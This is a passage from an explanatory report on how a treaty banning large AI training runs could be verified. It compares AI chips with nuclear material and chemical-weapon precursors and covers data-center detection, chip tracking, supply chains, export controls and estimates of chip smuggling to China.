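2. Sellers would keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder was responsible for a chip that went missing, and auditors would make random checks.
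3. Manufacturers would build security features into the chips, for example to confirm their location.
4. Members would withhold chips from countries that stayed outside the safeguards.

Unlike a ban, the proposal would let developers keep training ever larger models, provided they met the safeguards and regulators did not find a particular run too risky. The same paper proposes a joint project, led by the United States and its allies, to carry out the largest training runs. Belfield doubts that China would join the AI agency at first, whereas the MIRI agreement can't begin without China. His version would require less of everyone and could start with only a small group of chip-producing countries, so it is much easier to imagine governments adopting it.

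Withholding chips would do much less for someone who wanted to stop advanced AI altogether. Belfield argues that it is effective because countries can't usefully stockpile chips, since each generation is out of date within a few years or even months. That is true of a country trying to keep up with the leaders, but a country trying to cross a fixed line of 10^24 operations can do so with old chips. A country with 10,000 H100s could do it in little more than a day, at the rate the MIRI paper assumes, and cutting off its future purchases would make no difference. A ban has to account for the existing stock, which is why the MIRI agreement is so much more intrusive.

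Belfield accepts that his agreement would encourage smuggling and efforts to make chips elsewhere, that countries could resent it as they have resented the NPT's division into haves and have-nots, and that China might see it as hostile. He answers that current export controls already create these problems and that, unlike them, his agreement would give China a way to regain access.

### The authors' own doubts

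Scher and colleagues claimed in November 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today". The claim rests on two judgements about the AI of that year. They thought that models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP were safe given the algorithms of mid-2025, and that the models existing in August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. If developers have since trained a model that is capable enough, banning new training runs would not be sufficient. Governments would also have to control what people do with existing models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder and more invasive. Anyone who relies on the claim now has to check both judgements against newer models.

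New methods could also undermine the agreement, which depends on AI continuing to need large amounts of compute for training. Some recent improvements have come instead from letting models compute for longer when they answer a question, and an entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues worry especially about a sudden breakthrough, because governments could see steady progress coming and lower the thresholds in time. Belfield similarly says his proposal would be "much less motivating" if scaling stopped working, algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

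MIRI's proposal would also let countries keep their chips, and it acknowledges that this shortens the warning time. A country that left the agreement with its data centers intact could start a forbidden run at once. If governments had dismantled the chips and the factories, it might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The proposal favors monitoring because the world could then keep using today's AI, and it expresses optimism that strong verification would be enough if governments were willing to enforce the rules.

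Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the agreement doesn't currently exist, and that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. They therefore describe a gradual route from transparency and confidence-building measures to the full agreement, which they say is how arms control has usually developed. They also warn that each delay lets more chips spread, gives governments longer to build secret facilities and allows models to improve. The gradual route may be the only one that governments would accept, but it could take so long that the agreement would no longer work.

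## AI chips compared with fissile material and scheduled chemicals

People who propose banning advanced AI by controlling its chips usually compare the chips to uranium or the ingredients of nerve agents. Both comparisons are partly right. The table lists seven properties that affect an inspector's job and shows, for each, whether chips are similar enough for the comparison to help.

| Property | Uranium and plutonium | Scheduled chemicals | AI chips | Does the comparison hold? |
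|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary for the banned thing | Every bomb needs its own supply | Yes for the listed agents, but unlisted chemicals can also be weapons | Needed to train a leading model, hardly at all to copy one | For the first copy only |
| Number of makers | Large specialised plants in some countries | Many ordinary chemical plants | A handful of companies | Yes, and chips are the easier case |
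| Signature | Radiation, and particles that stay behind | Samples reveal which chemical is present | Heat and power use while the chips run | Weakly |
| Amount for one weapon or model | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | No single figure | Depends on how long the chips run | Only if inspectors count time as well |
| Consumed in the making | Yes | Yes | No | No, chips are more like centrifuges |
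| Civilian use | Fuel for power stations | From almost none to bulk trade | Most of what AI chips do | Yes, especially with bulk chemicals |
| Going out of date | Hardly at all | Slowly | Within a few years, though old chips still work | No |

### What nuclear inspectors count

Nuclear inspectors spend most of their effort on uranium and plutonium. Baker (2023) gives two reasons in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a study he did mostly as a contractor for OpenAI. Obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, since design and assembly are relatively simple. The two materials are also unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and give off radiation.

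Chips are similarly hard to do without for training a leading model. But a bomb-maker needs fresh material for every bomb, while a developer needs the large cluster only to train the model, which can then be copied. A government can therefore still prevent a neighbour's second bomb by controlling uranium after the first, but it can't prevent copies of a dangerous model by controlling chips after the model has been trained.

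The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a standard unit for how much material matters, the "significant quantity". The IAEA's glossary defines it as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The current values are:

- 8 kg of plutonium.
- 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, in highly enriched uranium. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235.
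- 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below that level, which is roughly what 10 tonnes of natural uranium contain.

These figures allow for material lost in manufacturing. Baker reports that critics think they are still too high and that a state could make a weapon with half to an eighth as much.

No number of chips corresponds to 8 kg of plutonium, because a small cluster can do the same work as a large one if it runs for longer. A unit that combines chips and time works better. One H100-day is the work one H100 does in a day. Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues used for their 16-chip limit, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 11,700 H100-days. It would take 100 H100s about four months, 1,000 about twelve days and 10,000 about 28 hours.

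For comparison, the IAEA estimates how long a country would take to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb, assuming it had already built and tested everything else. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, such as oxides, one to three months for material still inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Baker finds that the agency typically inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Some critics consider this schedule outdated because modern plants enrich uranium much faster than those operating when the agency set it.

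By this standard, 100 chips are about as urgent as low-enriched uranium and 1,000 are about as urgent as plutonium metal. A data center with 10,000 chips could cross the line faster than anything on the IAEA's list. Monthly visits would be nearly useless there, so inspectors would have to monitor it continuously. The IAEA already leaves cameras, seals and automatic counters in nuclear plants between visits.

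The nuclear figures also have a firmer basis than compute thresholds. A chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, whereas a compute threshold is only a judgement about what current algorithms can do. The nuclear figures are disputed by a factor of two to eight, but that is small considering how long the agency has used them.

### Chips as centrifuges

The main weakness of the uranium comparison is that uranium ends up inside the bomb, while chips stay in their racks after a training run, ready for the next one. Chips are therefore closer to centrifuges, as Sastry and colleagues suggested. A centrifuge also stays behind when its product leaves, and it can start on another batch. Centrifuges pose a similar dual-use problem too. According to Baker, operators can rearrange the centrifuges that make reactor fuel to produce weapon-usable uranium.

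Nuclear controls already cover machines, so this weakens the case for a ban less than it may seem to. A group of supplier countries began drawing up a "trigger list" in 1971. According to the IAEA's glossary, the list includes equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process or produce bomb material, and a supplier may export such equipment only if the IAEA applies safeguards (its inspections and accounting) to the material involved. Another list covers dual-use items that could make a major contribution to a bomb. Governments that have accepted a stricter inspection agreement, called an Additional Protocol, must also report where they manufacture centrifuges. A chip register and export controls on chips would follow the same pattern.

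Centrifuge plants are easier to inspect than data centers in one respect, because their product can be weighed. An inspector can compare the uranium that went into the plant with the uranium that came out, and measure how enriched it is, without watching every machine. If some is missing, the operator has to explain why. A data center takes in electricity and data and produces a file, which can't be weighed. Counting the chips shows only what the center could have done, so an inspector needs a record of the computation to learn what it did.

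Nuclear material also leaves traces. Baker describes how inspectors found particles of man-made uranium in samples from three suspected sites in Iran, which the Iranian government struggled to explain. Chips removed from a warehouse would leave no such particles. Investigators would have to look for electricity bills, delivery records or a witness, and a careful owner can falsify some of these.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms inspectors depend on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that nobody has an equivalent way to detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. Researchers who try to work out how a neural network functions from its weights can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. The paper is right about inspecting models, which is a good reason to inspect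 chips instead. Counting chips and adding up FLOP are the kind of physical measurements that inspectors need. However, they establish only the size of a training run, and a big run can still produce a harmless model.

Training doesn't consume chips, so inspectors would have to track each registered chip until somebody destroyed it. The IAEA, by contrast, can end safeguards on nuclear material once it has been used up, diluted too far to be of concern or made practically irrecoverable. A chip that a government hid on the first day of the treaty could still be used to break the ban years later.

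Chips go out of date, unlike uranium, but this does little to help a ban with a fixed limit in FLOP, because old chips can still reach it. Better chips also make inspection harder. A limit of eight kilograms of plutonium will be the same amount of material in twenty years, but a limit of 16 H100-equivalents already comes to only seven of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, and it will come to fewer chips as they improve.

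Chips are a better target for controls than centrifuges as long as the chip supply chain stays concentrated. Only a few companies make high-end AI chips, and they would find it very hard to hide a factory, whereas several governments have built secret nuclear facilities.

### Chemicals that industry buys in bulk

A common complaint about controlling chips is that nearly everything people do with them is legitimate. Chemical weapons inspectors have faced the same situation since 1997. The three schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention run from agents with almost no peaceful use to substances that factories make by the thousand tonnes. The treaty's Verification Annex tells governments how much of each a plant may handle before they have to declare it, and how much it may handle before inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can make routine visits.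 These are yearly amounts per plant or site, from the text in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* and, for the last row, from India's national authority, NACWC:

| Category | Declare above | Inspect above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, research and medical facilities | 100 g | 100 g |
| Schedule 2, part A chemicals marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other part A chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
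| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Schedule 1 has the tightest rules. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. It must make most of its supply at a single small facility, in reaction vessels of no more than 100 litres each. Schedule 3 has the loosest rules and allows far larger amounts. On the OPCW's declaration forms, the top range for a plant's yearly output is "above 100,000 tonnes". The UK government (2025) still requires any site that expects to make more than 30 tonnes in the coming year to declare it in advance.

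The MIRI agreement's prohibited runs, monitored runs and small runs that anyone may do correspond loosely to the tight, moderate and light controls in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention also provides a model for the agreement's rule against selling chips to non-members, since its members may trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with each other.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, published by Uppsala University, think dual use is a harder problem for AI than for chemical weapons. They point out that sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, while a cluster of chips can train either a medical model or a cyberweapon. But sarin is a finished weapon, and a fairer comparison for the chips is a Schedule 3 chemical, which may have many lawful buyers. Their stronger point is that an AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability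 is dangerous, not just whether a substance is present. At a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 plant, inspectors look above all for any Schedule 1 chemical that shouldn't be there, and they can test a sample for it. A compute threshold avoids that judgment by banning every training run above a certain size, including some harmless ones.

The treaty has a second safeguard that a compute threshold lacks, because it bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. Someone who makes a new nerve agent for use as a weapon breaks the rules even if the schedules don't list it. Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look, but the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", in the wording that the Parliament of Canada reproduces.

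As a result, governments have seldom needed to update the lists. According to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), they first changed the annex of chemicals in 2019, 22 years after the treaty came into force. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast this with AI, whose capabilities they think change every 6 to 24 months. A ban that consisted only of a compute threshold would be out of date within a few years.

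An AI treaty could copy the chemical weapons treaty by forbidding superintelligence and using a compute threshold only to decide which training runs to inspect. Miotti's draft takes roughly this approach. But purpose is a less reliable test for AI than for chemicals. Nobody secretly makes nerve agent by the tonne for an innocent purpose, but a developer who wants a better coding assistant might accidentally produce a dangerous model.

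Inspections of the chemical industry are also limited. Inspectors must give 120 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 3 plant, may normally stay only 24 hours, and may visit the same site at most twice a year. Each country's annual limit on inspections of Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants is three plus 5% of the sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites would therefore receive at most eight inspections a year, and one with 1,000 at most 20. This is enough to make cheating risky for a factory manager, but it falls far short of what supporters of an AI ban need, since they fear that a single missed training run could be disastrous.

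A government that suspects another of a violation can also demand a "challenge inspection" of almost any site. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that governments have not used these inspections against a violator backed by a great power. They suggest that an AI treaty should trigger inspections automatically when monitoring finds unusual computing activity, so that no government has to make an accusation. That would help only if the great powers had accepted the trigger in advance.

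### How well nuclear inspections have worked

Baker reviewed the nuclear record up to early 2023 to see what it implies for treaties on AI. For each of three kinds of agreement (treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American-Russian arms limits, and bans on nuclear tests), he found that the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure. Those systems also detected the few known attempts at serious violations. The sensor network for detecting nuclear explosions, for example, picked up all six of North Korea's known tests.

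Weaker systems did much worse. From the early 1970s, the IAEA's standard agreements let it check the material that governments had declared. It did that well, and no state has tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these agreements. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued a bomb by building secret facilities elsewhere, which the standard inspections missed. Iraq came closest, and part of its programme operated in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting. The world learned of the programme only after the United States and its allies defeated Iraq in 1991.

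Baker collects several explanations for this gap. The negotiators assumed that national intelligence agencies would find secret plants and tell the IAEA. They also thought that most countries couldn't build a complete fuel cycle on their own, that no government would let inspectors go anywhere they liked, and that inspectors had no good way of finding hidden sites. People drafting an AI treaty would be tempted to make similar assumptions, such as that satellites will find any cluster that matters, or that nobody outside a few rich countries could assemble one.

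After Iraq, governments agreed on the Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit far more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples almost anywhere. Baker thinks these have largely succeeded, but there is little evidence because few governments have tested them. Iran is the only country known to have pursued the bomb under such a protocol, and inspectors there detected undeclared activities but couldn't establish the details. Inspectors still depend on tips from intelligence agencies, for which Baker sees no substitute. Resolving doubts also takes a long time. In 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared activities existed in 60 of the 132 countries with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol.

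Inspectors can also find no violations in a country because they see only part of its activities. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA found all the material and facilities it safeguarded in India, Israel and Pakistan to be in peaceful use. All three countries have nuclear weapons, but the finding is accurate because their safeguards agreements cover only specified items, which do not include the weapons programmes. If an AI treaty allowed inspections only of the data centers a government chose to list, the inspection reports could be equally reassuring.

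Baker draws a cautiously optimistic lesson for AI. Although governments worry that inspectors will expose their secrets, nearly all have told the IAEA where their nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their missiles were. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, and Baker estimates that inspecting large data centers would cost roughly the same or less. His optimism depends on engineers first developing ways to check chips without exposing their owners' data, and on governments starting with a limited system that they can strengthen later.

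His estimate concerns AI development that needs very many chips, so it would not cover the MIRI agreement's search for clusters of more than 16. Some methods in the nuclear record also look less worth copying than others. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and checked what left the gate. MIRI wants inspectors to do much the same at chip factories. The United States and Russia dropped this kind of monitoring from their 2010 treaty, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. It might be more useful for chips, because a buyer can take them away and use them for years without any visible test.

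The more serious difficulty is that nuclear inspections improved in response to failures. Every strong system that Baker describes grew out of a weaker one, and Iraq's near success in building a bomb did more than anything else to strengthen the IAEA. Supporters of an AI ban may not get such a warning. No country has built a bomb while it belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but North Korea left it and had a weapon several years later, which gave other governments time to respond. A country that left an AI treaty with its data centers intact might need only a day or so to train a forbidden model. That would be too fast for diplomacy to prevent the training run, though whether the result would be a catastrophe depends on how dangerous the model is.

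### A ban without inspectors

Governments can also ban a weapon without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological and toxin weapons, but it created no inspectorate. Baker counts only two major non-nuclear arms agreements since the Second World War that require verification: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which its members have since abandoned.

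The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which showed the risk of relying on promises alone. Inspections might not have caught it, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous germ from a tiny sample, in equipment that also makes vaccines, so inspectors would have had no large stockpile to look for.

Someone can copy a trained model from a single small file, much as they can grow a germ from a small sample. A treaty that prohibited dangerous models but ignored the chips would therefore leave governments about as dependent on one another's word as they are under the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspectors can count chips before a model exists, and the closest working precedent is the monitoring of centrifuges and the uranium that passes through them.

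## Finding and counting the chips and data centers

To enforce a ban on large training runs, inspectors would have to find every group of chips that could finish a forbidden run in a reasonable time. The difficulty depends mainly on where governments set the limit. The chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP fill a large building, while those for a run of 10^24 FLOP fit in a few racks.

### How many chips a run needs

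A short formula gives the number:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (speed per chip × utilisation × time)

Speed is the peak number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the average share of that peak the developer achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend part of a run waiting for data from memory or other chips. Time is the length of the run in seconds.

A developer who wanted to complete 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would need about 37,000 H100s, assuming each performs 10^15 operations per second at 35% utilisation. Each chip would then do 3.5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP over the 7.8 million seconds in 90 days. At 1.2 kilowatts each, the 37,000 chips would draw about 44 megawatts.

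A run of 10^24 FLOP needs a hundredth as many chips, about 370, which draw less than half a megawatt, roughly what 400 American homes use. Sixteen H100s, the MIRI agreement's limit for an undeclared cluster, would take over five years to finish the same run.

These answers depend on the assumptions, especially the number format. A chip can store each number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and it works about twice as fast with 8. The speed of 10^15 is roughly right for an H100 using 16-bit numbers, but its peak with 8-bit numbers is 1.98 × 10^15. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for measuring data centers reports that most leading training runs now appear to use 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues also assumed 50% utilisation, which is why they expected 16 chips to need only two years. The table compares the two sets of assumptions.

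| | 16-bit numbers, 35% utilisation | 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| H100s for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 37,000 (44 MW) | 13,000 (16 MW) |
| H100s for 10^24 FLOP in 90 days | 370 (0.44 MW) | 130 (0.16 MW) |
| Time for 16 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP | 5.7 years | 2 years |

Inspectors should plan around the right-hand column, because a cheat would choose the faster format. They should also allow for a developer willing to wait a year, who could complete 10^24 FLOP with about 90 H100s on the slower assumptions and about 32 on the faster ones.

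The power figures are more reliable. The figure of 1.2 kilowatts per H100 comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), whose first author later co-wrote the MIRI agreement. The chip alone draws 0.7 kilowatts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole site draws about twice the rated power of its chips, which would be 1.4 kilowatts per H100.

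With newer chips, inspectors would have to find even smaller clusters. By Epoch AI's estimates, the average chip that Nvidia sells in 2026 has almost four times the rated performance of an H100. About 95 of them could complete a 10^24-operation training run in 90 days even on the slower assumptions, and Nvidia sells a single-rack system with 72 chips.

### What outsiders can see

The largest AI data centers are conspicuous. In November 2026 the biggest was a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon and Anthropic use. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, compared with 946 for Elon Musk's Colossus 2 in Tennessee and 824 for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin that would reach 2,263 megawatts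 in 2028.

Colossus 2 led the same ranking in September, so the top position changes quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. AI computing as a whole draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's power use.

Analysts at Epoch AI find most sites through company announcements, news reports and permits, then check satellite images for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. Together, these features distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. In one case they knew only that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana.

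The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much power a building uses, because the electricity that goes into the chips comes out as heat. Analysts count the fans, measure their width and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, this gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. But mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause large errors, as when analysts first put a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for its size.

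Estimating the number of chips from power adds more error. Epoch AI rarely knows which chips a building contains, so it infers the type from the owner's recent purchases and divides the building's power by the power each chip needs.

The method also works on sites in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and the processing speed of 81,000 H100s. That is about 18% of Colossus 2's power but 7% of its computing capacity. Huawei's chips need more electricity for the same work, so a secret site using them would be easier to notice.

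Epoch AI's method has three limits that matter for a ban. First, it usually starts from information that owners have published or filed, and a government hiding a data center would publish nothing. Second, overhead images of some buildings reveal little. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of chips. Third, Epoch AI generally tracks sites that will reach about 100 megawatts, with a lower bar outside the United States, and it warns that smaller ones are harder to find. The 10^26 run in the example would draw 44 megawatts, less than half the usual threshold.

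These limits are probably worse in China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters but treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because the data cover only some of the country's clusters and information about its computing infrastructure is scarce. Other analysts also can't easily check the estimates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse satellite images, and that a rival model from the research firm SemiAnalysis is sold only to companies.

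A government with its own satellites and access to electricity records could do better. Scher and colleagues expect satellites to be very useful for finding clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents. They would also have inspectors visit every site with unusually high power use, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants, in case somebody had converted one into a data center. They argue that burying the power lines would do little to hide a data center, because the digging would take a long time and be visible to satellites.

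### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart doubt that searching for buildings would catch a determined government. They imagine a government splitting a training run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, though whether developers can train well across so many sites is a separate question. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide already exceed 10 megawatts, and any of these could hold such a cluster. A navy could also supply the power, since the United States has at least 100 naval reactors that each generate tens of megawatts or more.

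Data centers will become even harder to find as chips need less power for the same computation. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computation per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued for five years, a run that takes 44 megawatts today would take about 4 megawatts.

They have two further arguments for following the chips. The first is that most data centers have nothing to do with AI, which used less than a fifth of the industry's electricity in the 2024 estimate they cite. Inspectors who had to visit every large data center would waste most of their time and would ask to enter buildings that run a government's classified networks. AI's share has probably grown since that estimate, which weakens the point a little. The second is that the supply chain is concentrated, with fewer than 20 factories making the advanced chips.

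Chip tracking also has a weakness, because it only works for chips that inspectors have counted at least once. AI chips don't look very distinctive, and once a batch disappears from the records, inspectors must again rely on heat, power lines and informants to find it. Scher and Thiergart accept this and recommend monitoring both chips and buildings, though they consider chips the more reliable of the two.

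Inspectors could keep track of counted chips by visiting the data center, checking the chips against a list and leaving cameras to show that nobody removes any. Governments could do this immediately, but they would have to let foreign inspectors in.

Alternatively, each chip could report its own location. Servers in several countries would send the chip a message, and it would sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. This would reveal only the chip's general location and spare the owner an inspection. But anyone who extracted the key could sign replies from somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against tampering before rival governments could rely on this method.

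### Who makes the chips

Nvidia designs the vast majority of leading AI chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the rest. A manufacturer then prints the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. Another supplier makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked beside the die to feed it data. Other factories package the parts together, test them and build them into servers.

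The notes to the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty draft identify the steps in chip production that depend on the fewest companies or plants. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Most AI chips use versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. The plants that make AI chips will change as designs move to more advanced processes, as Nvidia's newest is doing, but there will still be few of them.

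One suggestion is to track the lithography machines as well as the production steps that the MIRI agreement would monitor. Outsiders can already estimate how much passes through some of these steps. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents a database of how much advanced logic, memory and packaging the leading chip designers use.

According to the same notes, inspectors could tell an AI chip from a phone chip by its large HBM capacity and its circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. The memory test is already unreliable, because it would probably miss Huawei's Ascend 950PR. Epoch AI reports that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of these chips in 2026, and that they probably use a cheaper, slower kind of memory because HBM is scarce in China.

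China's own chip production matters more than any other country's because China is the most likely source of chips outside American control. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. By that measure, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes a lower estimate of 1% to 2% of American production, which David Feith cites in a piece for the Hudson Institute.

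Memory is the main constraint on China's production of AI chips. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in quantity, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. Analysts who took apart Huawei's main chip of 2025 found foreign parts, including logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI assumes Huawei will use up its stockpile of such parts during 2026.

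Epoch AI set out to answer whether China could match American AI companies, and all this shows that it would struggle to. But a ban would have to prevent individual training runs, and by the formula above, 880,000 H100-equivalents would make more than 2,000 clusters that could each complete a 10^24 run in 90 days. Inspectors would therefore need access to factories in China as well as Taiwan, however small the Chinese share is.

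Outsiders also disagree about how many chips Huawei makes. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) draws on other analysts' estimates to reach about 800,000, and suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Even if that explains the gap, a treaty would have to define which chips count before anyone could compare totals.

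### Export controls

In 2023 the United States widened its 2022 controls on chip sales to China, and in April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted imports of the H20.

American policy has since loosened. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency responsible for export controls, issued a rule allowing it to approve such sales case by case. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100 and more memory, so a million of them would provide more computing power than all the chips Huawei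 is likely to make in 2026. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that three million would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 at the earliest.

Controls on chipmaking are stricter than controls on chips. In September 2026 Epoch AI still described American limits on lithography machines as a major obstacle for Huawei. Chinese companies can also get computing power by renting chips located abroad, which the rules generally allow.

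Even a permissive licensing rule makes chips easier to count, because a licensed sale creates a record of the buyer. Smuggled chips leave a false record or none.

### How many chips have been smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3% of the world's.

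Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. For the supply side, it collected court cases and press investigations into chips that had gone missing on their way to legitimate buyers, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters most and has the least evidence behind it, because Epoch AI guessed that investigators detect about a quarter of the chips, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the demand side, it estimated how many dealers in China sell smuggled chips and how many each one sells. The supply side gave a median of about 530,000 and the demand side about 700,000. The rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both estimates depend on press reports and probably count some of the same chips.

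Earlier estimates are lower, but their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the American defence think tank CNAS, puts the 2024 total between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s if the sellers were telling the truth.

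Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on dealers or informants. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a comparison of customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smuggling would explain most of the difference, but customs records don't prove it.

Two cases show the difficulties inspectors would face. In March 2026 American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two colleagues. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports the allegation that they sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through intermediaries, using false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. If so, auditors who only counted boxes would have found nothing wrong. In the other case, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites, the Singapore cloud company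 Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the rest went to China. Still, the discrepancy was found by comparing a delivery record with a physical count, as a treaty's inspectors would do.

Export controls are in one respect harder to enforce than a treaty would be. Reselling smuggled chips isn't illegal within China, so dealers operate fairly openly and the Chinese police have no reason to stop them. The police would have a reason if China had joined a treaty. But the smugglers in these cases were private businesses seeking profit, and a treaty would also have to deal with governments, which can forge better documents and keep witnesses quiet.

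### Chips that have already been sold

Chips already sold are harder to register than new ones because they are scattered among companies, universities and private owners, some of whom bought them second-hand or illegally. These chips also lack firmware for reporting their location. Manufacturers could add some tracking through an update, but owners could refuse to install it, and Scher and colleagues don't expect the security of current chips to withstand attack by a government. There is also no reliable record of which chips have broken down.

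The problem is most serious for the chips that exist when a treaty starts, and it grows each year. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the total at the end of 2025. Inspectors could account for most chips by dealing with a few cooperative owners, but the rest would be harder to account for.

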